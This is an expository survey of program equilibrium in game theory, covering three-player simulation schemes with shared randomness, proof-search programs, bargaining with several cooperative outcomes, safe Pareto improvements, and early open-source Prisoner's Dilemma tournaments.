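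Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, remove the defecting equilibrium by changing the definition of equilibrium. In their version, a player who considers switching does not take the other's choice as fixed, but assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b, which represents how similar the two are. With the usual payoffs, switching from defection to cooperation costs a player 1 and brings an expected gain of 3b, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/3. (With the payoffs in their paper, b must be above 1/2.)

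This solves the selection problem only for players who reason this way. As the paper acknowledges, a player who thinks their choice has no effect on the other player's would defect however similar the two are. In the paper's experiments, nine language models were told how similar they were to their opponent. Six went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, while GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout.

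Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the similarity score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, which contain no information about what the opponent will do. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that if the similarity measure is the same for every pair of programs, the only equilibria are those of the base game. A designer facing a program that relies on such a score could submit DefectBot and earn 4.

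## Three or more players and the need for shared randomness

All the games so far had two players. Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players, in which each player who cooperates adds 1 to everybody's payoff and each player who defects adds 2 to their own. Everyone earns 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, but a lone defector earns 4.

### How the simulations multiply

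The obvious three-player version of εGFB cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents, cooperating if they both do. Each run starts 2(1−ε) further runs on average, so the expected number of runs at the nth level of simulation is (2(1−ε))ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, this is 1.8 at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth. If ε is 1/2 or less, the expected total number of runs is infinite.

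If ε is below 1/2, the programs may never finish at all. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt:

```
h = ε + (1−ε)h²
```

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1−ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that h cannot exceed the second. With ε = 0.1, a run therefore halts one time in nine. The three players' actual moves come from separate runs, so all three programs halt in one game in 729.

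Raising ε does not help in this game. DefectBot earns 2 plus 1 for each opponent that cooperates outright. This averages 2+2ε, which is more than 3 once ε exceeds 1/2. So any ε large enough to keep the expected number of runs finite also makes defection the better choice.

### Simulating one opponent

A program can avoid the problem by picking one opponent at random, simulating only that one and copying its action. Each run then starts at most one more simulation. Three such programs always cooperate for the same reason that two εGFBs do, even if their designers chose different values of ε.

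Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Player 2 may simulate player 1 directly, or may simulate player 3, who may have copied player 1. Cooper and colleagues calculate that players 2 and 3 each defect with probability q(1−ε)/(1+ε). Player 1 gains q by defecting but loses q(1−ε)/(1+ε) from each of the other two players' defections, so player 1 does not benefit from the switch if ε is at most 1/3.

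The players could also simulate each other in a circle, with player 1 checking player 2, player 2 checking player 3, and player 3 checking player 1. But designers who choose separately whom to check may leave a player unchecked. If players 1 and 2 check each other and player 3 checks player 1, all three cooperate, but player 3 could switch to DefectBot and earn 4 because neither opponent checks player 3.

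One simulation is not enough when a punishment has to target a particular player. In another game from the same paper, players 2 and 3 can each add 3 to everyone's payoff or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3. To find out, player 1 has to look further back and at both opponents.

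### One sequence for everybody

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program takes the sequence as an input, so a program that simulates another can decide which part of the sequence it reads. For the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the program could be:

```
Shared-sequence program:
  let T be how many numbers come before the first one below ε
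  if T = 0, cooperate
  otherwise, run all three programs on the sequence
    with its first T numbers removed, then with T−1 removed,
    and so on down to 1
  if every run cooperated, cooperate
  otherwise, defect
```

Every simulation starts closer to the first low number than the program that called it did. A program that starts at that number acts without simulating anyone, so all the branches stop there.

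Suppose ε = 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T = 3, and the programs imagine three rounds before the real one. The last column shows what happens if player 3 instead submits a program that defects whenever the first number it reads is above 0.8:

| Round | Numbers the programs read | All use the shared-sequence program | Player 3 deviates |
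|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04 … | all cooperate | all cooperate |
| **2** | 0.81, 0.04 … | all cooperate | player 3 defects |
| **3** | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 … | all cooperate | players 1 and 2 defect |
| **4 (real)** | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04 … | all cooperate | players 1 and 2 defect |

Player 3's program cooperates in the real round, because 0.62 is not above 0.8, and earns 1. It would have gained from defecting only if its first defection had come in the real round. But nothing in a program's sequence shows whether the current round is the real one, and with ε = 0.1 a first defection is nine times as likely to come in an earlier round. A first defection raises the program's payoff by 1 if it comes in the real round and lowers it by at least 1 if it comes earlier.

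The one-shot game has become a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and only the last round's payoffs count. Unlike εGFB, these programs can base their moves on everyone's actions, including their own, in every earlier round, so they can also play strategies such as win-stay, lose-switch.

The programs always halt, but they repeat many simulations. With T = 3, one program's move takes 63 simulations, only nine of which are different. With T = 9, the average value of T when ε = 0.1, a move takes 262,143 simulations, only 27 of which are different. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite for small ε, but that storing and reusing results makes it finite.

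DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had already used a shared random signal to stop simulations among several players. A device gives every program the same signal at the same depth of simulation. As Cooper and colleagues point out, the programs in this scheme must also reveal their probability of choosing each action, so a program that only outputs an action would not fit.

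### Different values of ε

On AXRP, Filan worried that the good results depended on everyone using the same scheme for counting rounds. Oesterheld agreed that this was a drawback compared with the original εGFB, although some differences between schemes do less harm than others.

If the designers choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, at the latest when they reach a number below the smallest ε, but they no longer agree on which round it is. Suppose the sequence above continues 0.57, 0.01, and player 3 uses ε = 0.02 while the others use 0.1. Players 1 and 2 take the real game to be round 4, but player 3 takes it to be round 6. In player 3's version of the past, players 1 and 2 reach the number 0.04 in round 3 and start again as if there had been no earlier rounds.

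This doesn't affect whether three shared-sequence programs cooperate, because none of them ever sees a defection. It would matter if the designers had agreed to take turns at something, because players 1 and 2 would play their parts for round 4 while player 3 played the part for round 6. Play also no longer matches a repeated game, so the general proof that nobody gains by deviating doesn't apply.

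### Different random sources

The designers may pick different public sources of random numbers. When Filan raised this, Oesterheld answered that the programs would halt once both sequences had reached a low number, but he later corrected himself in a note in the transcript. Each program passes its own sequence to every program it simulates, so halting works as usual, and each simulates a repeated game in which all players use the same numbers. But the simulated games differ from program to program, and the programs' actual moves are uncorrelated, as if each had only private random numbers.

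Oesterheld illustrated this problem with an example in which one player, Alice, defects with some small probability. Her two opponents simulate her with different random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other sees everyone cooperate. The first then punishes her in the real game, expecting the other to join in, but the second cooperates. If the punishment works only when both carry it out, Alice can often get away with defecting.

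In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. If Alice is the first pirate and defects, she gets 14, and a partner who cooperates gets nothing. Pirates can also hire lawyers. If two of them do, the lawyers enforce an equal split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

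With a shared sequence, both partners see the same defections and hire lawyers together, and full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/5. With separate sequences, if Alice defects in 10 per cent of games, each partner sees her defect at most 10 per cent of the time, and both do at most 1 per cent of the time. The partners could instead punish her by defecting, which one of them can do alone. The table gives Alice's average payoff if they detect her as often as possible:

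| Partners' response to a defection | Alice defects 10% of the time | Alice defects 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Hire a lawyer** | 10.39 | 10.75 |
| **Defect** | 8.69 | 10.66 |

Responding with defection deters Alice from defecting occasionally, but if she defects 75 per cent of the time, she earns more than 10 against either response, and mixing the two responses does not help. Looking at more rounds does not help either, because Alice can base her choice on the number just after the first low one, which stays the same in every round that a given partner imagines. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on halting, programs that learn about each other only by simulation have no fully cooperative equilibrium in this game unless they share random numbers.

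The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, because Alice loses 1 for each opponent who defects, whatever the other one does. Suppose she defects with probability q against two shared-sequence programs that use ε1 and ε2. They then defect with probabilities of at least (1−ε1)q and (1−ε2)q. Alice gains q and loses at least the sum of these two probabilities, so she cannot gain overall if ε1 + ε2 is at most 1. This calculation is unpublished, and it requires neither a common ε nor a common random source. Cooper and colleagues prove a more general result for programs with separate random sources and a common ε. It covers every game in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, including the one where player 1 has to punish the right opponent.

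### Punishing private random numbers

A shared random sequence does not help if Alice can ignore it and use her own random numbers to decide. Cooper and colleagues therefore have their programs check whether a simulated program reads its private random numbers. If it does, the program running the simulation sees a special symbol instead of an action, and the strategies in their main proof punish this symbol as they would a defection.

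The check is stricter than it needs to be. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program's action depends on the private numbers, so the check only tests whether the program reads them. A program that reads one and cooperates whatever its value gets the same symbol as a program that tosses a coin and defects.

A designer who doesn't know this rule could easily break it. Suppose player 1 submits the program that simulates a random opponent and uses a private number to pick that opponent. Players 2 and 3 submit shared-sequence programs that follow the rule. Their programs detect the symbol and defect unless they act without simulating anyone, and player 1's program usually copies them. All three designers wanted to cooperate, and player 1's program would have worked if it had taken its random numbers from the shared sequence.

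Filan thought this rule would be hard to coordinate on, since people might feel that how they use their own random numbers is their business. Oesterheld called this a reasonable point and suggested that the response to private randomness should depend on how much harm it can do. If someone could steal any one of 20 resources and the others have to guard the right one, a random choice is suspicious. Choosing a password at random isn't suspicious, and if players had to use the shared sequence for it, everyone could predict their passwords.

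Ignoring the symbol is also unsafe, because the symbol hides the action. If a program treated the symbol as cooperation, an opponent could read one private number, discard it and always defect.

### Where the shared numbers could come from

DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players without a trusted third party could all use the same "natural" source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the designers could create one themselves. Each designer puts a random string of bits in their program, and the programs combine the strings into a seed from which they generate the sequence. If the other designers choose their strings at random, no designer can bias the result.

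This still requires agreement on where to put the strings, how to combine them and how to turn the seed into a sequence. A finite string also produces only finitely many sequences, so there is a longest possible imagined game. A program that detected it was in the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation, and defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they do not settle the question.

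Designers would have less to agree on if a central device ran the simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that simulates all the players together and shows them the result before they act. The simulated players also see a simulation, and so on, but each time there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the device does not start another. Each simulation starts at most one more, however many players there are, and all the players in it see the same earlier results. The device supplies both ε and the random source, so the designers do not have to choose them, but they all have to use the device.

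### Proof searchers with more than two players

Proof searchers need no random numbers to cooperate in the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. If each DUPOC cooperates when PA proves that both its opponents cooperate, the Löbian circle for two DUPOCs also works for three, even if their implementations differ.

It is less clear what proof-based programs can achieve in games like the pirates'. On AXRP, Oesterheld said nobody had proved that shared random numbers let these programs reach all the outcomes that simulating programs can reach with such numbers. He was fairly sure that they do, probably by combining proof search with something like εGFB's outright cooperation.

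Mixed groups of three are also largely unexplored. Oesterheld's 2022 theorem and the framework that Duclaux and colleagues formalised both cover only two players. The argument for three DUPOCs seems to extend to two DUPOCs and one shared-sequence program. A proof that all three cooperate would lead both DUPOCs to cooperate, and the third program would then encounter only cooperation in the rounds it simulates. But nobody has published a full proof, which would have to cover every possible random sequence.

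## Games with several cooperative outcomes

Designers who want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma all aim for the outcome in which each player scores 3. Many other games have several cooperative outcomes, and designers may prefer different ones.

When a game has several cooperative outcomes, being able to read source code does not determine which one the players reach. By Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which Cooper and colleagues restate for any number of players, there is a program equilibrium for any payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least their guaranteed payoff. This helps players who choose an equilibrium together, but when players write their programs separately, each additional equilibrium is another one the other designer might be aiming for.

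### Rival demands

In an invented game, each of two players chooses plan A, plan B or a fight. The calculations about this game are unpublished. If both choose plan A, player 1 earns 6 and player 2 earns 4. If both choose plan B, player 1 earns 4 and player 2 earns 6. Every other combination is a conflict and pays each player 1. Neither player can earn less than 1, so the folk theorem allows every outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently.

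Player 1 prefers plan A and adapts CwC accordingly:

```
CwC-A:
  if the opponent's code is identical to mine, choose plan A
  otherwise, fight
```

Player 2 writes CwC-B, which is the same except that it chooses plan B with its copies. The designers then face this game:

| | Player 2 submits CwC-A | Player 2 submits CwC-B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits CwC-A** | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 submits CwC-B** | 1, 1 | 4, 6 |

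As with CwC, two copies of either program are in equilibrium. If each player submits the program that favours them, both earn 1.

CwC and CwC′ also fail to cooperate with each other, but either designer would gladly adopt the other's text. In this game, the player who gives way earns 4 and the other earns 6. If player 1 thinks player 2 will submit CwC-B with probability b, player 1 expects to earn 6−5b from CwC-A and 1+3b from CwC-B, and so should submit CwC-A whenever b is below 5/8. The same reasoning applies to player 2 with the plans reversed. If each designer thinks the other has a 50% chance of giving way, both will refuse to give way and earn 1.

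### Proof searchers with two plans to choose from

A robust program does not solve this problem. DUPOC-A chooses plan A if PA proves that its opponent chooses plan A, and otherwise fights. DUPOC-B does the same with plan B. Two DUPOC-As choose plan A even if different people wrote them, by the same Löbian argument as for two DUPOCs. But DUPOC-A and DUPOC-B fight each other, because neither ever chooses the other's plan and so neither finds the proof it needs.

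A designer might try to write a program that accepts either plan:

```
Flexible prover:
  if PA proves that the opponent chooses my favourite plan,
    choose that plan
  otherwise, if PA proves that the opponent chooses the other plan,
    choose the other plan
  otherwise, fight
```

If both players submit this program with their own favourites, they still fight. Player 2's program chooses plan A only after failing to find a proof that player 1's program chooses plan B. PA cannot prove that a search fails, so it cannot prove that player 2's program chooses plan A. Player 1's first search therefore fails, and player 2's fails for the same reason, so neither program chooses its own designer's favourite. Each program's second search looks for a proof that the other program chooses its own designer's favourite. That is false, so these searches fail too.

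For similar reasons, player 2's flexible prover fights DUPOC-A. It would give way to DUPOC-A if it first searched for a proof about the opponent's favourite plan. But if both designers use this search order, their programs fight too, because each program's first search needs a proof that the other program's first search fails.

### Programs built from repeated-game strategies

Simulating programs can also pursue different outcomes. To turn a repeated-game strategy into a program with Oesterheld's construction, a designer needs the strategy's opening move and its reply to each action that the opponent might have taken in the previous round:

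```
Grounded program:
  with probability ε, play the strategy's opening move
  otherwise, run the opponent's program on my own code
    and play the strategy's reply to whatever it outputs
```

εGFB is the grounded program that cooperates as its opening move and copies as its reply. When two grounded programs with different strategies play each other, each chain of simulations works like a repeated game between those strategies.

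Suppose player 1's strategy opens with plan A, replies to plan A with plan A, and replies to anything else by fighting. Two copies of this strategy always choose plan A. If player 2 uses the corresponding strategy for plan B, player 1's program always chooses plan A or fights, and player 2's always chooses plan B or fights, so every game ends in conflict, whatever the values of ε.

More accommodating strategies would open with the designer's favourite plan and then copy the opponent. As when εGFB meets the defect-grounded program, the two players' chains may then end in different actions:

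| Player 1's ε | Player 2's ε | Both choose plan A | Both choose plan B | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | **0.1** | 25% | 25% | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| **0.5** | **0.1** | 74% | 2% | 4.77 | 3.31 |
| **1** | **0.1** | 90% | 0% | 5.50 | 3.70 |
| **1** | **1** | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

In εGFB, ε only has to be small enough to deter defectors. In games with several cooperative outcomes, raising ε also makes the designer's favourite plan more likely. Player 1's best reply to a copying program with ε = 0.1 is to choose plan A every time, but if both designers have their programs always choose their own favourite plan, the programs always end up in conflict.

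If the programs could read a shared random sequence, as in the three-player schemes, they could use it to pick one of the two plans with equal probability and earn 5 each on average. This compromise is obvious because the game is symmetric, but many games are not.

### Different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study designers who all want a fair outcome but disagree about what is fair. In one of their games, the players earn 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Three standard principles recommend three different outcomes:

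| Principle | What it maximises | Recommended outcome | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | the sum of the payoffs | both choose B | 4, 1 |
| **Egalitarian** | the lower payoff | both choose S | 2, 2 |
| **Nash** | the product of the payoffs | a shared coin toss between B and S | 3, 1.5 |

None of these principles favours a player by name, and each has respectable arguments for it. If one designer is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian, their programs will choose different outcomes and earn nothing.

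Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that learn to play repeated games. The agents see each other's actions but not each other's source code. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated. In two games like the one above, separately trained agents that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse. Both gaps appeared even though the scoring gave full marks to any outcome that was best under at least one of the principles in the experiment. In one game, some agents mistook an opponent's different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

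The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable principles. If its opponent seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list explains. In the repeated version of the game above, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

However, a longer list is easier to exploit, because an agent that accepts two principles ends up following whichever one a stricter opponent insists on. Each designer therefore has a reason to list only the principle that favours them, and if both do, their lists may not overlap. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robustness and exploitability as fundamental.

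### Making disagreement cheaper

Designers who cannot agree on an outcome may still be able to agree that conflict should do less damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or hold back, and can send either an army or just its leader. If both send armies to demand the desert, they go to war. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither can predict what the commissions will do.

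The countries could instruct their commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions then face a problem with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands as they would have made with armies, and neither country gives up any bargaining power. If both demand the desert, the result is a harmless disagreement between leaders instead of a war.

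Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves no player worse off, and it is safe if we can be certain of this without estimating how likely the experts are to choose each action. The argument assumes that the experts never choose an action when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

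A player can sometimes make such a change alone. In another example, two robots share a resource and choose between two projects. Player 2's robot guards the resource because player 1's robot would otherwise steal it. Player 1 instructs their robot not to steal, so player 2's robot no longer needs to guard the resource. Player 1 also changes how their robot values the outcomes, so that the choice between projects has the same structure as before. Player 2 only has to let their own robot play as usual.

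When both sides have to change their instructions, each wants to be sure the other has too. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can produce any safe Pareto improvement, provided that each player's default payoff is at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the desert example, each country could submit a program that plays the modified game if the opponent's program is identical, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. This program compares texts just as CwC does, so two countries that wrote it separately could still go to war if their versions differed by a single space.

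Players can check some of each other's commitments by watching the game, without reading code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study such commitments in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, including promises not to use certain actions.

The players still have to choose the same improvement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of two countries that would replace a war with a lottery. One insists on odds that match its chance of winning the war, and the other insists on 50 per cent. Either lottery would be better for both countries than fighting, but they may fight because they disagree about the odds.

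### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to reduce how much the designers have to agree on. Each of their programs contains an ordinary program, called the default, and an extra step for cases where the two defaults would produce a bad outcome. In the simplest version, each designer specifies one replacement for each bad outcome, and the programs use it only if both designers specified the same one. If player 1's designer would replace a conflict with a fair coin toss between the plans, and player 2's designer would replace it with a lottery that chooses plan B 60 per cent of the time, the conflict goes ahead.

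A more flexible version uses sets of acceptable outcomes:

```
Renegotiating program:
  if the opponent is not a renegotiating program,
    run my default program on it
  otherwise, work out what our two defaults would do together,
    and which outcomes each of us would accept instead
  if some outcomes are acceptable to both,
    pick one by the selection rule and play my part in it
  otherwise, play my part in the default outcome
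```

A set may contain only outcomes that leave both players at least as well off as the default outcome. The selection rule must pick an efficient outcome from those that both players accept, meaning that no other outcome they both accept would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, designers can guarantee themselves at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome of the game. In the game with plans A and B, the efficient outcomes are the two plans and the lotteries between them, so this payoff is 4 for each player, the same as a player would get by accepting the other's preferred plan.

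To see how the programs reach this guarantee, suppose the defaults are CwC-A and CwC-B, which would fight and earn 1 each, and the programs can also choose joint lotteries. Player 1 would accept plan A, which pays 6 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and would also accept any outcome that pays player 2 exactly 4 and player 1 between 4 and 6. Player 2 would accept plan B and any outcome that pays player 1 exactly 4 and player 2 between 4 and 6. The only outcome both would accept pays them 4 each. A lottery can produce it by choosing each plan with probability 3/8 and a conflict with probability 1/4. Both players still demanded their favourite plan, but they now earn 4 each instead of 1.

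These additions seem safe for player 1 because they never give player 2 more than plan A does. Also offering the fair coin toss would be riskier, because player 2 might otherwise have accepted plan A and received 4, but could now reject it and hold out for 5.

A program must be able to adjust its set of acceptable outcomes to the opponent's. Suppose both players would accept an outcome that pays 5 to player 1 and 3.5 to player 2. If player 1 always added the outcome that pays 4 to each, the selection rule might pick that one, and player 1 would get 4 instead of 5. If player 1's program can read how the opponent's program chooses its set, it can offer player 2 a payoff of 4 while keeping at least 5 for player 1.

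The guarantee does not remove all the waste, since the lottery in the example still ends in conflict a quarter of the time. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may fail to do much better even if they renegotiate over many rounds and each round improves the outcome for both. For example, each player may believe that the other will eventually concede almost everything, and so offer only tiny concessions.

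### What the designers still have to share

The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. It also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way will accept more outcomes rather than fewer, and that adding outcomes that are better for both players never makes the selection rule pick a worse outcome for either.

The players must agree on a selection rule, though not on which outcome is fair. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to quarrel over the rule, because a player who dislikes it can adjust their set of acceptable outcomes to get the same result as under a rule they prefer. They compare choosing a rule to agreeing on a programming language. But players can fail to coordinate even without a conflict, as the designers of CwC and CwC′ do.

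More importantly, each program must recognise the other as a renegotiating program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it can do this by checking whether the other's code follows a set template, and leave relaxing this assumption to future work. If two designers had the idea independently and wrote different templates, each program would treat the other as an ordinary opponent and run its default. With CwC-A and CwC-B as the defaults, the programs would fight, even though both designers had planned for this situation. A published template would help, and designers could all use it even if they wanted different outcomes.

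Each designer must also be certain that accepting more outcomes will not make the other player bargain harder. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that this condition is mild, because an opponent gains nothing by punishing a player for offering a better fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé wrote their paper, has since found a problem with this. Its April 2026 research agenda credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the program offers its fallback to any renegotiating opponent, however aggressively that opponent bargains. Suppose player 2 expects player 1 to hold out for plan A. Without a fallback, player 2 would accept plan A, because it pays them 4 and a conflict pays 1. With a fallback that pays 4, player 2 loses nothing by demanding plan B, and earns 6 if player 1 gives way after all. Player 1 may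 therefore earn 4 instead of 6.

According to the agenda, the program needs reworking. The likely fix is to offer the fallback only to opponents that do not bargain harder because of it. To do this, a program would have to verify how its opponent would have bargained without the offer. Nobody has yet formally confirmed that this fix works.

Even that check might not be enough. The agenda describes a party that demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part in the scheme, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. The other side cannot tell from the code that the prospect of a fallback raised the demand, because the demand is 60 per cent in both cases. Researchers have not settled whether a player should refuse to renegotiate with such a party.

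## Programs by different authors in tournaments and from language models

The proofs so far concern programs that do exactly what their designers intended. People who enter tournaments make mistakes, run out of time and try to trick one another, and few know which designs they will face. Their programs have played each other in at least three tournaments. More recently, researchers have had language models write programs for these games and judge strategies written in ordinary prose.

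### The 2013 tournament

An early version of εGFB appeared in the announcement thread for a tournament that drew 21 entries. Each entry was a single function in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and played every other entry once. It received its opponent's source code but not its own, and had ten seconds to choose whether to cooperate or defect. Programs scored 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0.

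In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Alex Mennen (2013) announced that Margaret Sy had won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. Their programs chose at random without looking at the opponent's code. Sy's defected 80 per cent of the time, and the other two defected half the time. The average score was 29.4, whereas each program would have scored 40 if all had cooperated. With these payoffs, an average of 29.4 means that programs cooperated in roughly half of their moves.

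Luck decided much of the order. Sy's program should have cooperated in about four of its 20 games, but it did so only once, and the chance of so few is about 7 per cent. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28. A participant therefore reran the whole tournament 100 times:

| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | How the program played |
|---|---|---|---|
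| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.08 | cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.15 | copied a simulated opponent if it passed a test, otherwise defected |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 34.95 | defected 80% of the time at random |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.37 | copied a simulated opponent unless it saw a chance to exploit it |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.48 | defected half the time at random |
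| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.03 | defected half the time at random |
| **Three CooperateBots** | 24 to 28 | 26.1 | always cooperated |

The top two programs in the rerun examined their opponents but defected against nearly all of them. selbram's program averaged what DefectBot would earn if about eight of its 20 opponents cooperated. Another participant found that all but two of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's in the original run would always have cooperated with DefectBot.

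Random play would have done badly in a tournament full of εGFBs. With these payoffs and a small ε, a program that cooperates a fifth of the time earns about 1.2 from εGFB, while one that always cooperates earns 2. But Sy's program could expect 2.8 from each CooperateBot. It could also gain by defecting against opponents that cooperated because they had simulated it a few times and happened to see it cooperate.

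### What went wrong between the serious entries

selbram had not set out to write a defector. The program was a version of εGFB with an extra check, meant to make it defect against CooperateBots, random programs and anything else that did not properly simulate its opponent. selbram had expected many more programs of the same type, and "mutual cooperations" with them. In the original run it never cooperated.

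To show its own code to a simulated opponent, a program had to be a quine, meaning it reproduced that code itself, because the rules did not supply it. Many programs produced a copy that worked the same way but had slightly different text. Although selbram's program ran its opponent, it also tested whether the opponent reproduced itself properly, so a detail of the text could again prevent cooperation.

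BloodyShrimp's program used the same detail to exploit opponents. It recorded the length of the opponent's code and defected if the length changed from one copy to the next, because most programs that changed length would do so only once. Otherwise it behaved as a copying program. According to BloodyShrimp, this trick produced several wins against cooperators and some of the program's mutual defections.

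Other failures were bugs. nshepperd wrote a relative of PrudentBot that used simulation, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that contained Scheme's ordinary command for running code. Most programs that simulated their opponents used that command, so the tournament didn't fairly test the design against them. nshepperd had also removed the part that exploited CooperateBot, fearing that other programs would punish it, but the tournament included three CooperateBots. HonoreDB's program had problems running on the tournament's software, and HonoreDB cut most of it shortly before submitting it. A third entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, but still submitted it.

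Quinn's program used the time limit to lower its opponents' scores. It waited nine seconds, so any program that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit, as HonoreDB's did. A program that timed out against a defector earned 0 instead of 1, while the defector still earned 1. Quinn expected these opponents to defect anyway and saw no reason not to lower their scores. Lowering a rival's score makes sense in a tournament, where it improves one's rank, but gains nothing in a single game between two strangers who care only about their own payoffs. Several entrants had guarded against timeouts with timers that stopped a slow simulation and made their program defect.

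The entrants were only partly independent. The rules forbade copying code but encouraged public discussion of strategies, and So8res published a tutorial on copying programs before the deadline. One person who submitted CooperateBot had first simulated the tournament in Python, using strategies from the discussion. CooperateBot did well in the simulation because many of those strategies tested whether their opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. That entrant did not really know Scheme and found the more complex programs too difficult to write in the time available. The field was therefore less sophisticated than the public discussion had suggested.

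### The 2014 tournament

The next year's organiser, who posts as tetronian2, changed the game to 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the rules in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*, programs were written in Haskell, had five seconds per round, and could run their opponents but not read their code. One reader objected that this was no longer a program equilibrium game, since programs such as CwC were impossible. The tournament still tests whether different programs that simulate their opponents cooperate with each other.

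In a repeated game, programs can simulate each other without using random numbers. In round 40 of a 100-round game, for example, a program can simulate what its opponent would do in round 41. If the simulated opponent also simulates only later rounds, the chain of simulations must end by round 100.

Eleven programs took part in the tournament. In each run, every program played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one remained or there was a tie. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the last three were CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, which cooperated with one another throughout and tied. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. Their authors had written different rules for doing this, but the differences did not stop the programs from cooperating.

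DavidMonRoBot's author limited the program to a few hundred milliseconds of simulation so that other programs would be less likely to time out while simulating it. Quinn had used a delay a year earlier to make such timeouts more likely.

The programs that failed to reach the later stages mostly defected too readily or punished defection too inconsistently. AnderBot defected at random after the opening rounds, and its opponents then stopped cooperating. Pip, the most elaborate entry at almost 500 lines, sorted opponents into many types and chose a plan for each. It never survived the first stage, and in later tests it always defected against its own copy.

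TatForTit, which won 32 runs outright, contained a mistake. Its author meant it to simulate the next round assuming that it would cooperate, but two swapped terms made it assume that it would repeat its last move. It won those runs by defecting near the end of its matches with DavidMonRoBot, which was still cooperating.

While testing a program, an entrant found that a simple TrollBot, which did the opposite of the action a simulation returned, beat one of the sample programs by 500 points to 0. This happened because a fault in the tournament software made time limits interfere with each other when one simulation ran inside another. Simulations that should have timed out could return an action instead, so the two programs' behaviour depended on software that neither author had written.

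The programs were also slightly less independent than they should have been under the rules, because the organiser entered two from the same participant. The participant had asked to replace SimpleTFTseerBot with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot.

### Text matching on Manifold

On AXRP, Filan recalled entering a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction market site. Entrants could submit up to three short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran too long were disqualified. Because of these limits, many people wrote programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a piece of text that signalled cooperation. One entry counted the ones and zeros in its opponent's code, presumably because 1 was the output for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

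Filan admitted that this did not quite make sense on reflection, though he thought simple text tricks were better than nothing for people who could not analyse the code properly. A program that looks for a signal accepts more opponents than CwC does, but a defector can include the signal too.

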